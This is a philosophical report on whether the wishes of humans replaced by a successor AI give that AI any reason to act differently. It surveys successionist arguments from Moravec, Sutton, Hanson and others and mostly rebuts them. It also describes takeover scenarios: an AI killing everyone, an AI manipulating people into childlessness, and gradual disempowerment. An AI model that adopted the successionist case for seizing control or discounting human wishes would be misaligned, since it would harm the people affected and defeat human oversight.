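# The moral weight of human preferences if a successor intelligence replaces us

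## The question and the ideas it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect, and some hope, that a more capable kind of mind will one day take over humanity's role of deciding what happens on Earth and beyond. In this report, such a mind is a successor, and the humans who lose that role, living or dead, are the replaced. Do the feelings and preferences of the replaced give a successor any reason to choose differently? The irrelevance claim is that they do not. It is easy to confuse with successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that handing over to it would be good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gradually gained momentum. The two views are separate, since a person could welcome an AI heir and still think it would owe the replaced a great deal, or dread the heir and still think that human dread gives it no reason to do anything.

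Suppose a successor governs the Earth, and forty thousand people still live in a river valley, relying on its water and the power from its dam. They want to go on living there. The successor could use the same water and power to run computers on which several million digital minds would lead contented lives. *Eigenism* (2026) explains that if a human life takes many resources to sustain and is prone to suffering, and the same resources could support many more contented digital minds, then utilitarian logic points toward replacing humans altogether. The paper opposes this conclusion.

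Two hundred years later, the last person in the valley has died of old age. The townspeople left a vault of frozen cells and a letter asking the successor to use them to bring up human children there. Nobody who signed the letter will learn what came of it. The successor can keep the vault cold or use the power to run a few more minds. Its earlier decision about the water could make living people suffer, but this one can't hurt the people who wrote the letter. An argument for leaving people the water may therefore not support honoring the letter.

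### Two choices and three times

In this story, humans first decide whether to create a successor, and the successor then decides what to do with the valley. An argument about the human decision does not settle the successor's. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*, argues that artificial minds would live significantly better lives than ours and that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. Shiller is advising humans, and someone could accept his advice and still hold that a successor, once it exists, must not take water from people who are using it. Someone could also think that building the successor was a crime and that the successor, which did not commit it, has interests that count like anyone else's. The two decisions are connected in one way, because humans considering whether to build a successor have to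 predict how it will treat them.

Human interests might also count at three times. Before a replacement, people can fear it and oppose it, and their fear is a harm even if the successor never arrives. During it, they may lose their homes, their lives or their power to decide. After it, there may be no people left to care. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) similarly distinguishes Going Extinct, which is a process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, and compares them to dying and being dead. Those whom Torres calls equivalence theorists think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short in the process. Further-loss theorists think the condition afterwards is bad as well.

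Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, but adds that the process of going extinct could hurt more than an ordinary disaster. In ordinary disasters, people console each other by saying it is not the end of the world. Torres draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who expects that knowledge of imminent extinction would leave many of us despondent and detached from much of what gives our lives value. That distress would end once everyone was dead, so anyone who thinks human wishes still count after that needs a reason other than felt distress.

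### Four routes

What "after" contains depends on how the replacement happened, and there are at least four ways it could.

Killing everyone is the plainest way for a successor intelligence to replace us. Torres describes a superintelligence that does this over a week, and a version so sudden that nobody has warning or feels pain. The painless version is philosophically useful because it removes fear and grief but still deprives more than eight billion people of the rest of their lives. Epicureans, who hold that death cannot harm the person who dies, will find little to object to in it, while their opponents will see an enormous harm that nobody experiences.

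Humanity could also die out because people stop having children. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, distinguishes killing-extinction from dying-extinction and accepts only the latter. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to accept Benatar's view, after which the species dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was under pressure. But if the superintelligence had simply worked out which words make humans comply, their childlessness would not really be voluntary. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, allow for a related case, in which AI leads humanity to extinction even though humans could have prevented it at every point along the way.

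Humans can also lose control while they are still alive, as in the valley before the last death. Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. The paper stresses that this could happen to people who survive and are materially prosperous. Delegation alone does not count as disempowerment under this definition, because people who delegate may keep the right to decide and the means to change the arrangement.

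The loss also doesn't require a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes companies that replace human workers with AI and then use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement, until the mechanisms that used to protect human influence stop working. This route is the hardest test of the irrelevance claim, or at least the clearest, because the people replaced are alive and may well be comfortable, and they object to somebody else making the decisions.

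Finally, humans might gradually change into something else, by modifying their bodies or by copying their minds onto computers. Philosophers dispute whether this is replacement. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and thinks that outgrowing our species might be very desirable. Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kind of moral agent we give rise to. Finneron-Burns disagrees with both. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if uploaded minds took over, even if they could do everything humans do. She thinks the difference may matter only from our own point of view, because we feel kinship with our kind.

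The dispute extends beyond gradual change. Torres points out that on Bostrom's definition a superintelligence that exterminated *Homo sapiens* would itself count as humanity, so "human extinction" would not have occurred. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive and want opposite things. For the irrelevance claim, it seems better to ask who objects than to try to settle what "humanity" means. People who refuse the change and lose their say to those who accepted it are among the replaced, whatever the new beings are called.

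### Feelings, preferences and welfare

The word "feelings" covers three things that an argument about successors must distinguish: experiences, such as the fear people in the valley feel when the river drops; preferences about one's own life, such as a farmer's wish to work her land until she dies; and world-regarding preferences, which concern how the world goes, such as the wish that there should always be humans somewhere.

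If only experiences counted, the successor could take the valley's water and deceive the people there with a convincing illusion of their old lives, since they would never feel the loss. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that gives its user any experiences they like for the rest of their life, raises the same issue for a single person. Most philosophers who discuss it take people's reluctance to plug in as evidence against hedonism, the view that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at that one example.

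The main rival view identifies welfare with getting what one wants, but its defenders must say which wants count. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers long afterwards, but Parfit never hears of it. It is implausible that this makes Parfit's life go better, so he rejects the unrestricted theory, on which every fulfilled desire is a benefit. He contrasts it with the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

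The boundary is less clear than it sounds. Suppose an exiled parent wants her children to do well and, unknown to her, an avalanche kills one of them. On the Success Theory, this is not bad *for her*. But if her children's lives go badly because of mistakes she made in raising them, that is bad for her, because she wanted to be a good parent and was not. Parfit argues that it makes no difference whether their lives go badly before or after her death. By the same reasoning, humanity's end might be bad for someone who spent her career working to prevent it, but not for someone who merely hoped humanity would continue.

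Another of Parfit's cases matters when one party can reshape the other's desires. Someone injects you with a drug that causes no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, and supplies the doses for ever. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, this makes you better off. Parfit finds that implausible and prefers to count only global preferences, which are about your life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. A successor that gave the townspeople strong, easily satisfied cravings and satisfied every one would fail that test if they would still have preferred not to have the cravings.

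On objective list theories, things such as knowledge or friendship are good for people whether they want them or not. None of these accounts settles how much preferences matter morally, because a preference might deserve respect even if fulfilling it would benefit no one.

### Moral standing, impartiality and consciousness

A being has moral standing if its interests count morally for its own sake. Its moral status is how much those interests count, or how strong its rights are, though many philosophers use the two terms interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* contrasts two views of standing. For a utilitarian, it means that the being's welfare is included in the sum that determines the best action. For most others, it means that there are reasons to act for the being's sake, which can conflict with doing what the sum favors. On the second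 view, beings with full moral status have very strong protection against killing and similar interference. Special circumstances may override this protection, perhaps when a great many lives are at stake, but there is still something to regret afterwards.

These reasons are impartial in the sense that they apply to every moral agent, including, in the encyclopedia's example, an intelligent Martian. A parent and a stranger both have a reason not to kill a child, and the parent has a further reason that comes from the relationship. A successor that was a moral agent would share the stranger's reason. Utilitarian impartiality, which counts equal interests equally whoever has them, is less reassuring for humans. Under it, a successor may not give the townspeople's interests less weight because they are human, but those interests don't get extra weight either.

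We assume here, for the sake of argument, that the successor and the minds it would run have moral standing. This assumption is the most favourable to the irrelevance claim, because it means their interests can be weighed against human preferences. Some people reject it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) starts from the idealist view that mind is more fundamental than matter, and argues that an AI without a living metabolism would be a "hollow" mimic with no experiences and that switching it off is permissible.

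If that is right, then on a hedonist account the digital minds have no welfare to weigh against human interests, and giving them the valley's water would benefit no one. A preference-based account may still give their interests some weight if a system can want things without experiencing anything, but it is far from obvious that such wants matter morally. The danger to humans would remain either way. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a machine need not be conscious or hostile to cause a catastrophe.

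### The non-identity problem

Some choices determine who will exist as well as how well they will live, which creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so almost any change in what earlier people did would have led to somebody else being born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells Parfit's standard example, in which a community can deplete its natural resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. It also changes when people conceive and with whom, so the people who live through the bad period would very probably never have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made them worse off. Combined with the intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone, this implies that depletion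 is not wrong, which is very hard to believe. Person-affecting views keep some form of that intuition. The total view drops it and adds up welfare regardless of whose it is.

Building a successor is a choice of this kind. Suppose humans rush the work and create digital minds with mediocre lives, when a slower project would have created different minds with excellent lives. The minds that exist cannot complain that the rush made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed.

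The problem does not weaken the complaints of people already alive when the successor takes over, but it begins to weaken complaints about the takeover as later generations are born. A woman born in the valley a century after the takeover would not have existed without it, so if her life is worth living, she cannot say that the takeover was bad for her. She can still complain about the water, because the successor makes that decision during her lifetime and one of its options leaves her worse off than the other.

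### Four strengths of the irrelevance claim

People who say that human feelings "won't matter" to a successor could mean any of four things:

1. Human preferences will not move the successor.
2. They give it no reason to act differently.
3. They give it a reason, but other reasons outweigh it.
4. They give humans no veto.

The first is a prediction about behaviour, and the other three are about what counts in favour of what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws this distinction between motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts, and normative reasons, which favour the action. In its example, a corrupt finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit motivates her, but it is not a good reason for her, as minister, to bring in the tax. The tax would also reduce child obesity, which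 may be a good reason for it, but she is indifferent to that. A successor could likewise be indifferent to the forty thousand, but that alone would not show that they gave it no reason to act.

Saying that a preference gives no reason is a much stronger claim than saying it is outweighed, and the two are incompatible. That a joke will embarrass someone is a reason not to tell it, even when the joke is good enough to tell anyway. An outweighed reason still counts, and it would have prevailed against weaker reasons on the other side. If the townspeople's wishes are merely outweighed, the successor should leave them the water whenever it can run its computers as well somewhere else, and it may owe them something when it can't. If their wishes give it no reason at all, it doesn't have to look for another river.

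A veto would be a reason that no number of ordinary competing reasons could outweigh. Some philosophers think that certain moral reasons work roughly like this and "silence" their competitors. On this view, if an act would take an innocent life, the pleasure someone might get from the killing doesn't count in its favor at all. Silencing could also work against the humans being replaced, if some of their preferences, such as a wish to see digital minds suffer, deserve no weight. Denying humans a veto is the mildest of the four claims. It follows from either "no reason" or "outweighed" but implies neither. Someone who accepts it can still believe that the people in the valley should keep their water in nearly every case that would arise.

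## Arguments that the feelings of the replaced do not count

People who welcome a successor rarely say that human preferences give the successor no reason to act differently. Their public claims are mostly weaker: that people will stop objecting, that something else matters more, or that humans have no right to stay in charge forever. Much of what they say is also advice to humans about what to build, rather than to a successor about how to treat us.

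### What the proponents said

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known answer to people who object. In Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), a profile for *Wired*, he predicts that by about 2040 robots will do every job better than people. In his scenario, taxes on automated companies pay for everyone to retire at birth, and the companies move some operations into space, where materials are plentiful and there are no regulators. One company then goes out of business, leaving its research division in space unsupervised. The machines there compete, improve and eventually want the Earth for themselves. Moravec doubts that humanity would last long after that, though he expects the takeover to be "swift and painless".

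Platt asked about the rights of people who don't want this. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec replied, adding that they should enjoy it because the wealth would be astronomical. He predicted that the objection would fade, but didn't answer the question about rights. He didn't say the objection was worthless while it lasted, and his next remark, that nobody would impose the robots on anyone, assumes it is worth something. He said people would choose whether to buy a robot that cleans the house, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that seems to have their best interests at heart.

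The appeal to choice fails in Moravec's own story, because the machines that take the Earth come from a bankrupt firm's abandoned laboratory, and no customer chose them. People also have to survive to get used to a change, so the forty thousand people in the valley might adapt to a lower river but not to being killed. And adapting to something, such as prison, doesn't show that people had no complaint to begin with.

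Moravec's forecast has a kinder side. By Platt's account, the machines should retain many of our priorities and values, since they will have developed from our programming. Moravec also expects them to take an interest in us, as we do in the origins of life, and perhaps to re-create human civilization in a simulation, which would cost them very little. So he doesn't seem committed even to the prediction that human preferences will leave a successor unmoved. (Being interested in someone as a historical curiosity is admittedly some way short of caring what they want.)

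Richard Sutton is the most eminent current advocate of succession. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards by trial and error. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development and recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He repeated the phrase in a 2025 keynote in Edmonton, where he also favored "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

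*Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* (Landymore, 2025) quotes Sutton's bluntest remark, from an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. If humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", Sutton said, he thought "it would be OK". This makes the loss of humanity acceptable only if the universe gains enough to outweigh it.

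Elsewhere Sutton mostly denies that humans have a veto. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he warned against the "feeling of entitlement" that we were here first and things should always go well for us. But he also said that change should be voluntary, not imposed, and called this a very important point. Taken at face value, that principle gives the wishes of the replaced a lot of weight.

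Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs a podcast about how to define and create what he calls a "worthy successor". The phrase can mean different things. The episode *Joe Carlsmith*, named after its guest, describes the successor as a wiser civilization that uses AI. Faggella took a more radical position at a symposium he organized in New York in September 2025, described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could spread it much further. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the "eternal locus of all moral value" would not be opposable thumbs.

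None of this makes human wishes irrelevant. Humans can be one home of value now even if they won't always be the only one. The word "worthy" also sets a condition that some successors would fail. And if consciousness makes the flame precious, a successor that cared about the flame would have some reason to care about the people in the valley, who are conscious too. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter at the same event that human extinction was fine by him "on the cosmic level", because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. But he can waive only his own objection to extinction.

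The closest thing to the strong claim comes second-hand, from Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley. He told the *Journal* that some AI researchers think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favor humans over AI. He thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold influential positions. Lanier is describing opponents, so their own version might be milder. If a preference is only a symptom of an infection, there might well be no reason to satisfy it. But even as Lanier puts it, the charge discredits only the preference for humans over AI. It doesn't discredit a farmer's wish not to die of thirst, which need not involve any view about AI.

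On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads its operating system, and then has nothing left to do. Musk had used the same image as a warning in 2014, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the new post as a reframing of that image. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, among others, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

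The metaphor does point that way. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) takes it to imply that humanity's last job would be to sit back and watch. But the post doesn't mention what humans want, and Musk's later remarks fit badly with replacement. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he wants a future in which humanity and AI both develop. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, he hoped to build freedom of thought and action into AI because he likes those values. He evidently believes that at least his own preferences about the future are worth acting on.

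### Who counts as a successionist

Vox defines "AI successionists" as people who see AI as our rightful heir, think it is wrong to try to keep the machines down, and believe we should hand over the world even if we go extinct. Not everyone at Faggella's symposium accepted the label. Some were transhumanists, who want to improve the species with technology and keep a version of it going. Others were posthumanists, who hope for descendants that move beyond humanity altogether.

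Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" hides how many other people also expect humans in their present form to disappear. According to Torres, successionists want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace us like an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject this and want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who argues that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who writes that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations.

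In principle, such people could hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay. Torres thinks coexistence would end in replacement, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use for other things.

The objection to the label seems right. For a family in the valley that wants to stay as it is, it matters little whether the minds that take the water began as software or as humans. But expecting ordinary humans to disappear is different from wanting it, and Torres acknowledges that Amodei would probably never say publicly that they should die out. The collapse argument also has a gap, because it assumes that posthumans would keep humans around only if humans were useful, and so that human preferences won't move them. That may turn out to be true, but posthumans who thought that other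 people's wishes gave them reasons might put up with neighbors who were no use to them, as people often do.

### Inevitability

Sutton's case that succession is coming has four steps, which he set out for Patel:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
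3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a mechanism that could drive the last step, in which competition pushes a business's owners to give up control once human managers only slow it down. This resembles the economic half of gradual disempowerment.

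The steps are plausible but not as certain as Sutton thinks. Governments have managed to forbid particular technologies without agreeing about much else. They agreed to ban biological weapons in the 1970s, although the Soviet Union then broke the ban with a secret program. The link between intelligence and power is also uncertain. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't see themselves as a group and never try. However, the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be far larger than the gaps among humans, and Ball's mechanism doesn't require the AIs to unite.

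Even if no single engineer or company can stop superintelligence, all of them together, or a government, may still be able to. Comments from people building AI make the problem look more like one of coordination than of inevitability. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large lab who described superintelligence as something "we cannot stop at this point". *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces another remark of Teslo's, that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer urged the industry in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

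But suppose Sutton's forecast is correct. It is still only a forecast, and he adds that the outcomes within it could be good or bad. Reaching the irrelevance claim takes a moral premise that he doesn't supply:

1. Succession will happen whatever anyone wants.
2. What nobody can prevent, nobody needs to justify.
3. So the wishes of people who oppose succession give nobody a reason to act differently.

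The second premise has some merit, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But it applies only to what nobody can prevent, which is far too little to support the conclusion. The fact that everyone dies eventually does not excuse murder. Even if some successor is bound to govern the Earth, it could arrive in ten years or in three hundred, it could take over by force or by agreement, and the people in the valley could keep their water or lose it. Patel told Sutton that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind he was being offered before agreeing to it.

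In his interview, Moravec says that people like him are "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", which suggests they have little influence over what happens. But he also says that everything will depend on how we create the machines, and that crafting them and the laws that control them will be the most important thing humanity ever does. If the crafting matters that much, people like him have some influence over the outcome.

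Inevitability might excuse the humans who failed to prevent a successor, but it gives the successor no reason to choose one way or another. A successor deciding what to do with the river can take the water or leave it, and while it is deciding, it can't treat its decision as already fixed and cite that as a reason for making it.

### Hindsight

Most species go extinct and humans are no exception, Sutton told the *Journal*. Talking to Patel, he wondered whether we might be like the Neanderthals, with a new group of people to come after us. Remarks like these suggest an argument that he doesn't spell out:

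1. Nobody now regrets that earlier species made way for ours.
2. Our successors will be placed as we are, so they won't regret that we made way for them.
3. If those who come afterwards have nothing to regret, the wishes of those who went before gave no reason against the replacement.
4. So our wishes give no reason against ours.

This argument fails at its third premise. Many millions of people alive today would never have been born if Europeans had not conquered the Americas. They can be glad that they and their children exist and still think the conquest was a terrible wrong.

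The philosopher R. Jay Wallace examines this combination of attitudes in *The View from Here* (2013). In one of his cases, taken from Parfit, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited. Once she loves her son, she can't sincerely wish that she had waited, because then he would not exist. Wallace argues that affirming what we love commits us to affirming the conditions that made it possible, which can include historical injustices, and he finds this disturbing. But the mother's inability to regret her decision doesn't make it right, because her present love for her son is not a reason she had at fourteen.

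Robin Hanson, an economist who once worked in AI research, asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make later people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that we probably are, but that nearly anyone created with a given set of values will be glad that the process didn't produce someone with different ones. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Since almost any successor would be glad to have the values it has, its gladness tells us very little about whether it should exist.

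Carlsmith thinks it makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. Perhaps someone could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong. If so, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to stop later generations from abolishing it. This test makes the considered preferences of the replaced decisive, which is close to the opposite of what the hindsight argument was supposed to show.

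The comparison with earlier species has another weakness. Whatever killed the dinosaurs did not choose to kill them, so their interests could not have been anyone's reason to spare them. Humans do choose whether to build a successor, and a successor chooses what to do about the valley. People also regret some extinctions. Many are sorry about the dodo, which is presumably easy for them because they don't owe their existence to its disappearance.

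### Descent

Moravec told Platt that his robots would be "a continuation of us" and would not make us extinct any more than children make their parents extinct. Sutton also compares creating AI to having a child, and asked the *Journal* whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off for doing the wrong thing.

Hanson has worked this comparison into an argument. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behavior and that of their descendants. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

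1. For at least the last ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
2. We are giving AIs tendencies to express and value the things our culture codes for, such as laughter, love, law and liberty, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build.
3. So AIs are literally our descendants.
4. Natural selection favors instincts to favor one's descendants, even those who differ greatly from oneself.
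5. So an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson offers the analogy of someone who argues that nobody should leave the Earth, because people in space would eventually outnumber people on Earth and might kill them. He thinks this argument is confused, because no space people exist yet and those who come to exist will be our descendants. In his view, AIs will also be our descendants, expanding into the space of possible minds.

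Hanson argues against people who want to halt AI development until they can guarantee AI's obedience. He concludes that one human preference, for our own kind over our AI descendants, rests on a mistake. He doesn't claim that AIs would be justified in killing us, and he thinks current AIs are far from being able or inclined to do so. His conclusion is narrower than the irrelevance claim, which covers all the preferences of the replaced, including the wish to go on living.

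Even the narrower conclusion doesn't follow. Natural selection can explain why an instinct spreads, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to have that instinct. Selection presumably favors men who father as many children as they can, but few people think men should therefore do so. The definition of "genes" is also very broad. A corporation codes for the behavior of its future employees and passes on much of human culture, but calling it our descendant wouldn't oblige us to give it our homes.

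Carlsmith concentrates on a different part of Hanson's case, about how values change. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be likelier to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson disputes both expectations. He argues that designers will make AIs fit human social roles, and that laws and incentives will restrain AIs as they restrain us. He also argues that human values have changed drastically over time, mostly through competition and accident rather than reflection, and would keep changing without AI. He concludes that only partiality toward an in-group is left to explain the extra fear.

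Carlsmith finds the first half under-argued. Training an AI to be useful in a human economy doesn't guarantee that it will share human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes the second half more seriously, and asks what follows if Hanson is right that our human descendants would drift until we found their world utterly valueless. He imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. For anyone who wants the future to have value, Hanson's premise therefore supports more control over what comes next, human or artificial. Carlsmith is uneasy about this conclusion. He thinks the wish to control future people can go badly wrong, and that Hanson is right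 to be wary of it.

The comparison with children fails because of how children treat their parents. Many people in earlier generations hated seeing their values replaced, but their children did not usually exterminate them. Most parents hand over the world gradually, and keep their home and much of their influence while they live. A successor that shut off the valley's water would be more like a son who evicts his elderly parents because he has found better tenants, and most people don't think being family excuses that. Patel made a similar point when he told Sutton that Nazis were human too. If we knew that the next generation would be Nazis, we would not be comfortable handing them power just because they were our kin.

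Hanson's opponents could also use the idea that AIs are our descendants to defend the replaced. Hanson expects AIs to inherit love, friendship, law and liberty, among other things. AIs that really had inherited these would understand owing something to the people who raised them, and would not need a new moral theory to see a reason to leave the valley its water. If they had inherited none of these things, Hanson would have no grounds for calling them our descendants.

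## Whether a successor would have any reason to heed them

Suppose the successor in the valley inherited none of the love, friendship or law that Hanson expects AIs to carry on. It knows that forty thousand people want their water and can predict how each will react when the river drops, but this knowledge doesn't affect its plans. Like the corrupt finance minister, it may be ignoring a good reason. People who agree about everything it will do can still disagree about whether it is ignoring one.

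### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. One of his imagined AIs cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It could understand people far better than we do and use that understanding only to get more sand counted.

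The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that they are all equally likely, or that engineers could easily build whichever one they wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about an AI turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be a good objection to a forecast, but it doesn't show that such an AI is impossible. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cautions that we can't presume an artificial agent is moral just because it is highly intelligent, so we need to find out its goals directly.

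*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) sets out a more philosophical objection. Perhaps some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. If more intelligent minds have more true beliefs, a superintelligence would need to have certain goals and couldn't have others. The objection is strongest when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts we can discover. A clever enough successor would then discover that taking the water is wrong, and leave it alone.

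David Hume would have rejected the first step. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he holds that reason is "no motive to action" and only directs impulses that come from elsewhere. He compares the emperor Nero, who murdered his mother, with a young tree that outgrows and destroys its parent. The tree stands in the same relations to its parent as Nero did to his. If wrongness were a relation the intellect could detect, Hume argues, the tree would be as guilty as Nero. He concludes that Nero's act is a crime because of the feeling of condemnation it arouses in us. The comparison is weaker than Hume needs, because Nero knew what he was doing and the tree didn't. A realist can say that this knowledge makes Nero guilty, and a successor that drained the valley would have it too.

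Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right that beliefs alone can't motivate action. If some beliefs can, an agent might still have stronger desires that override them, or it might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. A mind might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to our beliefs and desires. Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

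The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon are more hopeful. They argue that a mind superior to ours in every domain would also be better at ethics, and would therefore reconsider a murderous goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) replies with the example of a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing all humans violates the Ten Commandments and kill them anyway, because obeying the commandments is not part of its goal. If it considered switching to a better goal, it would have to compare the two by its existing standard, which is how many games of Go it will win.

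Häggström concedes that his reasoning would fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and anyone who learned it had to act on it. He is skeptical but doesn't rule this out. Philosophers who believe in a necessary link between moral judgment and motivation usually defend something weaker than the last condition. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines their view, motivational internalism, as requiring only "at least a minimal motivation" to do what one sincerely judges right. A successor could have a minimal motivation to spare the valley and a much stronger one to take the water.

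*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But humans are presumably genuine moral agents, and they often do what they believe to be wrong. The conclusion follows only if a "genuine" moral agent is by definition one that acts on moral truths, and then we'd have to ask whether a given successor meets that definition.

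The orthogonality thesis supports only the weakest form of the irrelevance claim, that human preferences will not move the successor, and strictly speaking only that they might not. It does not support the stronger claim that these preferences give the successor no reason to act, which would need a further premise connecting reasons with motives. Bostrom deliberately sets aside the question of reasons, because he wants to know what powerful systems might do, whether or not we could justify it.

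### What an indifferent successor has reason to do

Bernard Williams holds in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that you have a reason to do something only if you could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives you already have. A present desire may not give you a reason, because it may rest on a mistake. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Williams also counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional response as motives, so deliberation can start from these as well as from desires.

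On this account, a successor's reasons depend on what it is like. If it is as curious about its origins as Moravec expects, that curiosity might lead it, after deliberation, to leave the valley enough water. If it cares only about counting sand, and the townspeople neither help nor hinder the count, it has no reason to heed their wishes. The second strength of the irrelevance claim would be true of that successor.

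This supports the irrelevance claim less than it seems to, because it applies to everyone, not just the townspeople. The happiness of several million digital minds would give the sand-counter no reason to act either, so nobody can use Williams to argue that it ought to prefer them to the townspeople. His view also allows us to criticize someone who has no reason to act differently. He discusses a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive from which he could reason his way to treating her better. Williams denies that this man has a reason to change, but thinks we may still call him selfish and brutal. The people in the valley could say the same of the successor, and anyone deciding whether to build it would have good reason to listen to them.

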